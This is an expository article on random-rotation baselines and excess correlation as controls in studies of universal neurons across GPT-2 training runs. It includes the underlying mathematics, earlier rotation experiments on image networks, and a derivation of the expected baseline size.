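# Random-rotation baselines and excess correlation in studies of universal neurons

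## Matching neurons between two trained networks

A random-rotation baseline is a control in the study of universal neurons. Researchers take several neural networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training, and search for neurons, one in each network, that become active on the same inputs. Any two networks trained on the same text will resemble each other to some degree, so the search always finds some matches. To measure how much of a match depends on the individual neurons, researchers rotate one network's activations at random, repeat the search, and subtract the new correlation from the original one. They call the difference the excess correlation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) defined the measure in this form and applied it to retrained copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019.

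*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had earlier put forward the idea behind this search, the deliberately speculative claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The claim has practical consequences for interpretability research, which tries to explain what networks compute internally. If it holds, a detailed account of one model carries over to the next. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if every training run instead produces its own mechanisms, detailed manual study of one model makes less sense and building automated methods makes more. Comparing individual neurons is a strict test of the claim, since two networks can make identical predictions, or carry the same information in a layer, without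 sharing any neurons.

### What a neuron computes

GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a vector called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. The neurons being matched are in the MLP layers.

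An MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a normalised copy of the residual stream at one token, the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry of its input separately. In GPT-2 that function is the GELU, which passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost nothing. Neuron $j$ is one entry of the vector that comes out of $\sigma$. Its activation is

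$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{in}}^{j}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{\mathrm{in}}^{j}),$$

with $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{in}}^{j}$ the $j$-th row of $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}$. This is a single number for each token. The row determines which inputs make the neuron active, and the matching column of $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}$ determines what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 such layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all; the medium version has 24 layers of 4,096, or 98,304.

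To compare two neurons, researchers run both networks on the same text and record each neuron's activation at every token. Each neuron then has an activation vector $\mathbf{v}$ with one entry per token, and the same position in two such vectors refers to the same token in the same context. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and left out padding, line breaks and the markers that open a sequence. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which followed five small GPT-2 models through training, used 5 million tokens.

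The measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\frac{v^{i}_{t} - \mu_i}{s_i}\right)\left(\frac{v^{j}_{t} - \mu_j}{s_j}\right)$$

Here $v^{i}_{t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activations. The correlation is 1 when the two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. It does not depend on the scale of the activations, so a neuron with activations 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 over five tokens has a correlation of 1 with a neuron whose activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) chose correlation for this reason in *Convergent Learning*, an early study of unit matching in image classifiers.

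Correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which captures any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This suggests that correlation misses little where matches are good, although the check covered only image models and the strongest pairs.

### Why each neuron searches through all the candidates

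Two networks can differ in size, architecture, data or training method, but studies of universal neurons mostly vary only the seed, which sets the random starting point of a training run. Gurnee and colleagues treat this as the smallest possible change, so the similarity between networks with different seeds gives a rough bound on the similarity to expect when more than the seed changes. Still, when Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different starting points, some units in one network had no close counterpart in another, even though the networks' accuracies were all between 58.65 and 58.84 percent.

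One might hope to compare neuron 17 in the first network with neuron 17 in the second. The numbering carries no meaning, however. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector. Reorder the neurons of a layer with $\mathbf{P}$ and undo the reordering in the weights that follow:

$$(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top})\,\sigma(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}})$$

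The first step works because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each entry, so reordering the entries before or after it gives the same result. The second works because $\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{P}$ is the identity. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) use this argument to show that, for any number of layers, the reordered network has different weights but exactly the same outputs. A proposition in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) states that, for given data and training settings, a training run is equally likely to end at any reordered version of a network.

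Each neuron therefore has to look for its counterpart. For neuron $i$ in network $a$, the best-match correlation with network $m$ is the highest value that any candidate reaches:

$$\max_{j \in N(m)} \rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$$

where $N(m)$ is the set of candidate neurons. Li and colleagues allowed only candidates in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues allowed every neuron in the other model, which for medium GPT-2 means nearly 9.7 billion pairs for each pair of models. They avoided storing the activations by keeping running sums as the text went through, from which they could calculate all the correlations at the end.

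This procedure can match several neurons to the same partner. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment, which uses each candidate only once and makes the total correlation as large as possible. Li and colleagues ran both and found that they agree for most units, particularly the well-matched ones, but that where they disagree, the one-to-one match is often much worse. They suggest that one network may have six units for a set of patterns, such as faces, while the other has five. A one-to-one assignment then leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner, even though the other network covers the same patterns. Allowing shared partners is the more natural choice for testing whether a neuron has any counterpart at all. It also gives equal or higher correlations, because each neuron is matched to its best candidate in the whole network.

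### What a best match of 0.4 is worth

In the first layer of the image classifiers of Li and colleagues, best-match correlations ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3. Correlations near 1 need little interpretation, but a correlation of 0.4 is harder to interpret, because it means that a linear prediction from one neuron accounts for only 16 percent of the variance of the other. That could be a trace of a shared function, or it could be the correlation any neuron would have with its best match if that match were chosen from tens of thousands of candidates.

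Comparisons of whole layers have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes shuffling the pairing between the inputs to two networks many times, recomputing the similarity score each time, and using the spread of these scores to set a meaningful zero for the raw score. If the reported score is a maximum, the control must be a maximum too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports the best score over all pairs of layers, so it also takes the best score after every shuffle. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of electrical recordings from the brain, follows the same rule so that the control has "the same selection advantage" as the observed score.

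A shuffled control would set too low a baseline for neurons. If two activation vectors are unrelated and have $n$ independent entries, their correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0001 for 100 million tokens. The largest of some 98,000 such correlations would typically be a little over four standard deviations above zero, or about 0.0004. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even if the effective sample size were only a thousandth of the token count, the largest correlation would still be near 0.01. A match of 0.05 would be well above this baseline, as would a match of 0.4.

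Such a result would rule out little besides sampling noise. Both networks learned from the same text and represent much of the same information about it, so a neuron that is more active in computer code, for example, will correlate with many things in the other network that also vary with code. The shuffle removes these correlations along with all the others. Testing whether the two networks share individual neurons requires a control that preserves all the information in the other layer and changes only how that information is divided into neurons.

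### Axes and rotation

On each token, the $d$ neurons of a layer produce $d$ numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space. Across the whole text, the layer produces a cloud of these points. A basis is a set of $d$ directions, called axes, that are enough to specify the position of every point. The layer's native basis has one axis per neuron.

The native axes are one of infinitely many possible sets of axes. A rotation turns the axes rigidly about the origin and leaves the points where they are. It replaces the activations $\mathbf{v}$ with $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{I}$. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old neurons' activations, and the distance between any two points stays the same.

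Two neurons are enough to show what this does to a match. Suppose that neurons $u$ and $v$ in the second network are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and that neuron $a$ in the first network has a correlation of 0.9 with $u$ and 0 with $v$. The best match for $a$ is $u$, at 0.9. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$p = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

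Because $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, their variances add, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ returns the variances of $p$ and $q$ to the original value. The covariance of $a$ with either $p$ or $q$ is its covariance with $u$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$, because $a$ and $v$ are uncorrelated. So $a$ correlates with each new axis at $0.9/\sqrt{2}$, and its best match falls from 0.9 to about 0.64.

The second network has lost no information, since $u = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (q-p)/\sqrt{2}$ recover the original neurons exactly. Together, $p$ and $q$ also predict $a$ as well as $u$ did. They are uncorrelated, so their shares of explained variance add up to $0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81 = 0.9^2$. But the information about $a$ that used to lie along one axis is now split across two, so a search that looks at one axis at a time finds only part of it.

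A rotation does not always lower the match. If $a$ correlates with $v$ at 0.4 instead of 0, its correlation with $q$ becomes $(0.9 + 0.4)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.92, slightly higher than its correlation with $u$. This happens because the direction that best matches $a$ lies between the two neurons' axes.

### Features that lie between neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible property in common. If another network represents all of these features but groups them differently, it may have no single counterpart to such a neuron.

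A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so features interfere slightly with one another, which is tolerable as long as few are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were almost always active, but kept all five when each was rarely active. The five directions were spread out like the corners of a pentagon, so they could not all line up with the two axes.

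Whether axes matter also depends on the part of the network. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream itself, so one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding matrices to compensate without changing the model's behaviour. Its axes are therefore arbitrary in principle, but in practice they are somewhat special, an effect that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. MLP activations after the nonlinearity cannot be freely rotated in this way, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and so commutes with reordering the neurons but not with a general rotation. The layer therefore has a privileged basis, meaning that its structure encourages features to align with neurons, but this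 does not guarantee that they do or that two training runs align them in the same way.

Li and colleagues had already asked whether the units of one network fail to match those of another simply because one layer is a rotated version of the other. The random-rotation baseline uses this idea as a control for each neuron. It compares the neuron's best match in the other network with its best match after that network's layers are randomly rotated, which keeps the same activations but expresses them along random axes.

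## What a random rotation preserves and what it destroys

To find the rotated baseline for neuron $i$ in network $a$, researchers repeat its search through network $m$ after changing the axes of $m$'s recorded activations. Gurnee and colleagues write the activations of one layer as a matrix $\mathbf{V}$, with one row per neuron and one column per token. In medium GPT-2 each layer gives 4,096 rows. The procedure has four steps:

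1. Draw a square matrix $\mathbf{R}$ with 4,096 rows, in which every entry is an independent random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Compute $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{V}$. Its $j$-th row is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, and the $j$-th row of $\mathbf{R}$, written $\mathbf{r}_j$, supplies the weights.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between neuron $i$ and every row of $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{V}$.
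4. Do the same for each of the other layers of $m$, and keep the highest correlation found in any of them.

The excess correlation is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the set $M$ of comparison models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}(b_{i,m} - \bar{b}_{i,m})$$

Here $b_{i,m}$ is the best-match correlation of neuron $i$ with network $m$, and $\bar{b}_{i,m}$ is the highest correlation from the rotated search. Both are maxima over 98,304 candidates, so neither is higher just because its search had more candidates. The two best matches can be in different layers, but the baseline rotates each layer separately, so no candidate mixes neurons from different layers.

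The correlation $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}$ between neuron $i$ and the $j$-th rotated coordinate of a layer depends only on covariances:

$$\bar{\rho}_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{s_i\sqrt{\mathbf{r}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{r}_j}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ lists the covariances between neuron $i$ and each neuron of the layer, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the layer's covariance matrix, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of neuron $i$. Doubling the length of $\mathbf{r}_j$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only the direction of the row matters.

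### A Gaussian matrix in place of a rotation

Strictly speaking, $\mathbf{R}$ is not a rotation. The rows of a rotation matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, but a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has neither property. Gurnee and colleagues call $\mathbf{R}$ an approximate rotation, and Nandan and colleagues reuse the construction.

The substitution does not change the distribution of any individual $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}$. A Gaussian vector's probability density depends only on its length, so the vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The same is true of a single row of a uniformly random rotation matrix. The two kinds of row can differ in length, but correlation does not depend on the row's length.

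A Gaussian matrix differs from a rotation in the angles between its rows. The cosine of the angle between two independent Gaussian rows with 4,096 entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so any two rows are nearly at right angles. But the squares of a row's cosines with the 4,095 other rows add up to about 1, which is as large as the squared cosine of the row with itself, so the matrix as a whole is far from orthogonal. A rotation leaves every length unchanged, whereas this matrix, once divided by 64 so that its rows have a length of about 1, stretches some directions by a factor of nearly 2 and shrinks others almost to nothing.

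This has little effect on the maximum correlation. If the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations of neuron $i$ with the rotated coordinates are proportional to the cosines between the rows of $\mathbf{R}$ and one fixed direction. For a true rotation, these 4,096 cosines form a random vector of length 1, which has the same distribution as 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers divided by their joint length. For the Gaussian matrix, each cosine is an independent Gaussian number divided by the length of its own row. Both lengths are 64 to within about 1 percent, so the two maxima have nearly the same distribution, and a baseline of 0.2 would typically differ by a few thousandths. Correlations between neurons complicate the calculation, but they affect each row in the same way under both constructions, so the conclusion should still hold. It would fail in a layer of two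 neurons, where two independent rows could point almost the same way and leave no row near the perpendicular direction.

For a given pair of tokens, the rescaled Gaussian matrix preserves the distance between their activation vectors to within about 1 percent, so in this sense it is approximately a rotation. It does not preserve the covariance spectrum, which is the set of variances along a layer's principal directions. If every direction in a layer has variance 1, the variances after multiplication range from nearly 0 to nearly 4. The matrix is invertible, so in principle it removes no information, but recovering what lay along a direction with almost no variance would greatly amplify any noise.

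An exact rotation is easy to make. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure to a Gaussian matrix. The procedure subtracts from each vector the parts that lie along earlier vectors, then rescales the remainder to length 1. Even for 4,096 neurons, this takes a modern computer only seconds. Khosla and Williams (2023) also sampled exact rotations in *Soft Matching Distance*, and Robinson (2025) used them to estimate how strongly a network's ability to predict brain activity would be concentrated in a few neurons by chance.

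### What stays the same

A true rotation preserves the covariance spectrum as well as the distances between activation vectors. The covariance matrix becomes $\mathbf{R}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{R}^{\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues as $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. If a few directions account for most of a layer's variance, the rotated versions of those directions account for the same share after rotation, and the total variance is unchanged.

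Rotation also preserves anything that a linear readout can extract from the layer. If the weights $\mathbf{w}$ predict some quantity from the activations $\mathbf{v}$, the weights $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{w}$ give the same prediction from the rotated activations, because $(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{w})\cdot(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. The best linear prediction of neuron $i$ from all the neurons in the other layer is therefore exactly as accurate after the rotation as before. Khosla and Williams point out that the most popular measures of similarity between networks, including centered kernel alignment and canonical correlation analysis, are unchanged by rotation. With such a measure, the rotated baseline would always equal the original score, so the excess would be zero.

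The rotation also keeps the tokens in order, because $\mathbf{R}$ multiplies $\mathbf{V}$ from the left, which combines the rows (neurons) and leaves the columns (tokens) in place. Unlike a shuffled control, the baseline therefore includes the correlations that come from information both networks encode about the text.

### What disappears

The rotation removes the native axes. Khosla and Williams show the effect on the first layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, by displaying its 64 filters as small pictures. In the native basis, many of the filters are recognisable edge detectors. After a random rotation of the 64 axes, the individual pictures show hardly any trace of an edge detector, although the set as a whole still spans the same filters.

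A random rotation also destroys the characteristic activity of single units. After the GELU, a neuron's activation is never far below zero, and many neurons are close to zero on most tokens and high on a few. A rotated coordinate adds up thousands of neurons with positive and negative weights, and sums of many weakly related quantities tend towards a normal distribution. The change can be measured by skew, which reflects asymmetry, and kurtosis, which reflects the weight of the extremes. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that is on for 1 percent of tokens and off for the rest has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. In a random mixture of 4,096 such neurons, all independent, the skew is typically about 0.01 and the kurtosis about 3.07. Real neurons are not independent, and a layer with a few dominant directions will keep more of the original shape of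 its distribution.

The loss matters most for the neurons that these studies look for. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have very high skew and kurtosis even before the nonlinearity, while other neurons usually have values close to 0 and 3 at that point. A highly skewed neuron cannot correlate strongly with a normally distributed coordinate. For a neuron that is on for a fraction $p$ of tokens, the highest possible correlation is

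$$\frac{\phi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. At $p = 0.01$ this is 0.27, and the neuron reaches it only if its active tokens are exactly the 1 percent on which the coordinate is highest. A copy of the neuron in the other network would have a correlation of 1. Sparse activity alone does not produce a match, though, since two sparse neurons that respond to different tokens are almost uncorrelated.

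### The null hypothesis

The baseline's null hypothesis is that the other network's native axes match neuron $i$ no better than random axes of the same activation spaces do. If this holds, the two maxima in the formula for $\varrho_i$ have the same distribution, so their difference is zero on average. Gurnee and colleagues describe the baseline as the correlation to expect when no privileged basis exists, which is different from the correlation to expect between networks that have learned unrelated things.

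Suppose first that the second network is a copy of the first with its neurons in a different order. Every neuron then has a perfect counterpart, so its best match is 1. As Khosla and Williams note, every permutation matrix is orthogonal, so the copy is in a sense a rotated version of the original. But a permutation sends each axis onto another axis, which a random rotation of thousands of dimensions practically never does. Reordering the neurons also leaves the baseline's distribution unchanged, because a random rotation that follows a permutation is still uniformly random. After the rotation, the only available matches are mixtures of the second network's neurons, so the baseline is below 1 and the excess is positive for every neuron. The null hypothesis is false here, and the measure correctly gives a large excess.

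Suppose that each layer of the second network holds the first network's activations turned by a random rotation $\mathbf{Q}$. The two networks contain the same information, and a linear map recovers every neuron of the first from the second without error. The second network's native axes are already random mixtures of the first network's neurons. Applying another random rotation gives $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q}$, which has the same distribution as $\mathbf{Q}$, so the excess is zero on average, though individual neurons fall slightly above or below zero. Khosla and Williams call this possibility the arbitrary basis hypothesis, under which training runs arrive at similar subspaces but with arbitrarily rotated axes. They contrast it with the convergent basis hypothesis, under which the axes are similar too.

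Two networks with nothing in common would also have an excess of about zero, since both searches would find only sampling noise. The excess alone therefore cannot distinguish this case from complete agreement up to rotation, but the baseline can, because it rises above sampling noise only when the layers share information.

Gurnee and colleagues subtract the baseline and call a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remains, though they acknowledge that there is no principled choice of cutoff. This is not a significance test, which would draw many rotations and count how often the rotated maximum reaches the native one. The null hypothesis predicts an excess of about zero, so an excess of 0.3 can be strong evidence against it even though it falls below the cutoff.

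### Earlier rotations within a single network

Researchers had used random directions to question the status of single units for a decade before applying them to universal neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined the common practice of interpreting a unit by the images that activate it most. If $\boldsymbol{\phi}(x)$ is the vector of activations that image $x$ produces in a layer, the top images for unit $i$ are those with the largest $\boldsymbol{\phi}(x)\cdot\mathbf{e}_i$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is that unit's axis. They replaced $\mathbf{e}_i$ with a random direction and collected the top images again, for a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, using images that the networks had not seen in training.

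The random directions looked just as meaningful. One unit in the digit network responded to a round stroke in the lower part of the digit, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. Their evidence was visual inspection of a few rows of images, without a numerical score. People can usually find something in common among ten similar images, and, as they acknowledged, top images reveal little about a unit's behaviour on the rest of the data.

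Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a count. They tested the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, using images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. For each concept, they then divided the area where these regions overlapped the human labels by the combined area of the two. A unit counted as a detector for its best concept if this ratio was above 0.04, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

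The score fell by 80 percent under rotation. It should have stayed about the same if interpretable concepts lay in most directions, as the earlier result suggested. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other image collections, and interpretability dropped significantly in both. The rotation did not make the layer any less useful for classification, because undoing it and then applying the rest of the original network gives exactly the same answers.

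This is much stronger evidence than the rows of images, although a cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the qualitative results. The score counts distinct concepts, so part of the fall could also come from rotated units repeating the same few. Every unit, native or rotated, is above its own activation level equally often, so the fall cannot come simply from rotated units being less sparse.

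Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, builds on both experiments and offers a reason why the native axes stand out. He trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, with activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of along the neurons' axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and showed no alignment with the neurons' axes, which suggests that these axes normally stand out because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

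These experiments examine the axes of one network at a time, so they cannot show whether separate training runs arrive at the same axes. One run might produce separate units for lamps and tables, while a second produces units for other concepts or different combinations of concepts. Rotation would reduce the number of detectors in both runs' layers, yet many neurons in the first run would have no counterpart in the second. A neuron may also recur in every run without matching any label in the image collection, and Bau and colleagues' score would then not count it.

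## How large the rotated baseline should be

The rotated baseline can be below 0.1 for one neuron and above 0.9 for another, depending on how the other layer's variance is distributed and on which part of that variance the neuron follows. Gurnee and colleagues computed it using random matrices and gave no formula. The derivation below does not come from their paper or any other published source, and its numerical examples assume idealised layers.

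### The spread of the rotated correlations

If neuron $i$ is rescaled so that its activations have variance 1, the earlier formula for its correlation with the $j$-th rotated coordinate reduces to $\mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}_i / \sqrt{\mathbf{r}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{r}_j}$, where $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the vector of the neuron's covariances with the layer's neurons and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the layer's covariance matrix. The entries of $\mathbf{r}_j$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, so the numerator is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $|\mathbf{c}_i|$.

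The expression under the square root is the variance of the rotated coordinate. Averaged over random rows, it equals the trace of $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, which is the sum of the variances of all the neurons in the layer. Individual rows deviate from this average, typically by a fraction $\sqrt{2/d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

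and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the layer's $k$-th principal direction. This quantity is called the participation ratio. If $n$ of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $n$, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) notes, so it serves as an effective number of dimensions.

With 4,096 effective dimensions, the variance of a rotated coordinate deviates from its average by only about 2 percent, and one can treat the denominator as a constant. The rotated correlations are then roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation

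$$\tau_i = \frac{|\mathbf{c}_i|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}}$$

With 50 effective dimensions the deviation is 20 percent, and the approximation is noticeably worse.

### The same total on different axes

The covariance between neuron $i$ and neuron $k$ of the other layer is $\rho_{i,k}\,s_k$, the native correlation times the standard deviation of neuron $k$. Substituting this into the formula for $\tau_i$ gives

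$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\sum_k s_k^2\,\rho_{i,k}^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

So $\tau_i^2$ is the mean of the squared native correlations, weighted by each neuron's variance. The native search already produces everything needed to calculate it, so one can predict the spread of the rotated correlations without sampling any rotations.

A true rotation changes neither the length of $\mathbf{c}_i$ nor the trace of $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, so the weighted mean of the squared correlations is the same in every basis. A rotation can only change how the total is divided among the axes. In the native basis, one neuron might account for nearly all of it, with a correlation of 0.9, while the others are close to 0. On random axes, the total is the same but the correlations follow a roughly Gaussian pattern. The excess correlation measures how far the highest native correlation stands out from that pattern.

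If the native correlations themselves looked like Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\tau_i$, both searches would have about the same maximum, and the excess would be near zero. The excess can also be negative. Suppose that each layer of the other network has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and that neuron $i$ is proportional to their sum. Its correlation with each of them, and therefore with its best native match, is 1/64, or about 0.016. Some random axes lie closer to the direction of the sum than any native axis does, and the best of 98,304 would have a correlation of about 0.07. The excess would be about −0.05, even though the other network predicts this neuron perfectly.

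### From the spread to the maximum

The baseline is the highest of many such correlations. To leading order, the maximum of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\tau_i$ is

$$\tau_i\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For the 98,304 neurons of medium GPT-2, this gives $4.8\,\tau_i$, which is somewhat too high. A more accurate estimate is the level that one candidate in 98,304 exceeds on average, which is $4.26\,\tau_i$ for a Gaussian distribution.

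The maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates. In a search through a single layer of 4,096 neurons, the corresponding level is $3.49\,\tau_i$, so removing 23 of the 24 layers would lower the baseline by less than a fifth. The calculation assumes that all layers have the same $\tau_i$. In practice, $\tau_i$ will be larger for layers more closely related to neuron $i$, and those layers will mostly determine the maximum.

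Now suppose that a layer's variance is spread equally over $d$ dimensions, with variance $\lambda$ in each, and that a linear combination of the layer's neurons predicts neuron $i$ perfectly. Then $|\mathbf{c}_i|^2 = \lambda$ and the trace is $d\lambda$, so $\tau_i = 1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 equal dimensions, $\tau_i$ is 1/64 and the baseline is about 0.07. A neuron with an exact counterpart in the other network would have a best match of 1 before rotation and about 0.07 after it.

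With only 50 equal dimensions, $\tau_i$ rises to 0.14, and the leading-order rule gives a baseline of 0.68. This is too high, partly because the rule itself overshoots and partly because a correlation cannot exceed 1, which makes high values rarer than under a Gaussian distribution. The exact distribution is known when all dimensions have equal variance, because the correlation is then the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one. Its square follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(d-1)/2$. On average, one of the 98,304 candidates exceeds 0.56, and the expected maximum is about 0.57.

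The same calculation for other numbers of dimensions, still with 98,304 candidates and a perfectly predictable neuron, gives:

| Equal dimensions | $\tau_i$ | Leading-order rule | Level that one candidate exceeds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 13 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

In the last row the rule gives an impossible correlation, so it is useful only when the effective dimension is high.

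If the other layer predicts only part of the neuron's activity, every rotated correlation shrinks by the same factor, the multiple correlation $R_i$, which is the correlation between the neuron and its best linear prediction from the layer. A neuron with half its variance predictable has $R_i = 0.71$, which lowers the baseline in the 50-dimensional case from 0.56 to 0.40. The neuron's correlation with any axis of the layer, native or rotated, cannot exceed $R_i$.

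The baseline also varies between random draws, with a standard deviation below 0.005 in the 4,096-dimensional case and about 0.03 in the 50-dimensional one. Gurnee and colleagues average over four comparison models, which halves these figures if the draws are independent. One rotation per layer is therefore enough for their purpose, although a neuron within a few hundredths of the cutoff could end up on the other side of it with a new draw.

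### How many dimensions an MLP layer uses

A layer with 4,096 neurons may have far fewer effective dimensions. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small transformers with MLP layers of different widths and calculated the covariance matrix of the activations after the nonlinearity, the kind the rotated baseline uses. Their main models followed the design of Meta's LLaMA and had 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. When the MLP layers were four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2, the participation ratios were 13, 25 and 29, although the layers had 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and 3,072 in the other two.

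They also trained versions of GPT-2 with narrower layers than the original. In these models, the participation ratio settled at around 1 percent of the width, or about 20 dimensions for a layer of 2,050 neurons. Extra width increased the effective dimension only slowly. In the 130-million-parameter model, an eightfold increase in width raised the participation ratio from 14 to 53, though irregularly. Gurnee and colleagues compared different models, and the LLaMA-style layers use a different nonlinearity, but the results suggest that 50 dimensions is a more realistic assumption than 4,096.

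The participation ratio gives most weight to the few strongest directions, so one cannot simply look up a real layer in the table above. Jha and Reagen also calculated a second measure, based on the entropy of the variances, which is more sensitive to the many weak directions. For the same three models it gave 338, 582 and 717 dimensions. A real layer thus has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and a neuron's baseline depends on which of them it follows. If $a_{i,k}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with the layer's activity along its $k$-th principal direction, then

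$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,a_{i,k}^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Correlation with a strong direction raises $\tau_i$ much more than the same correlation with a weak one.

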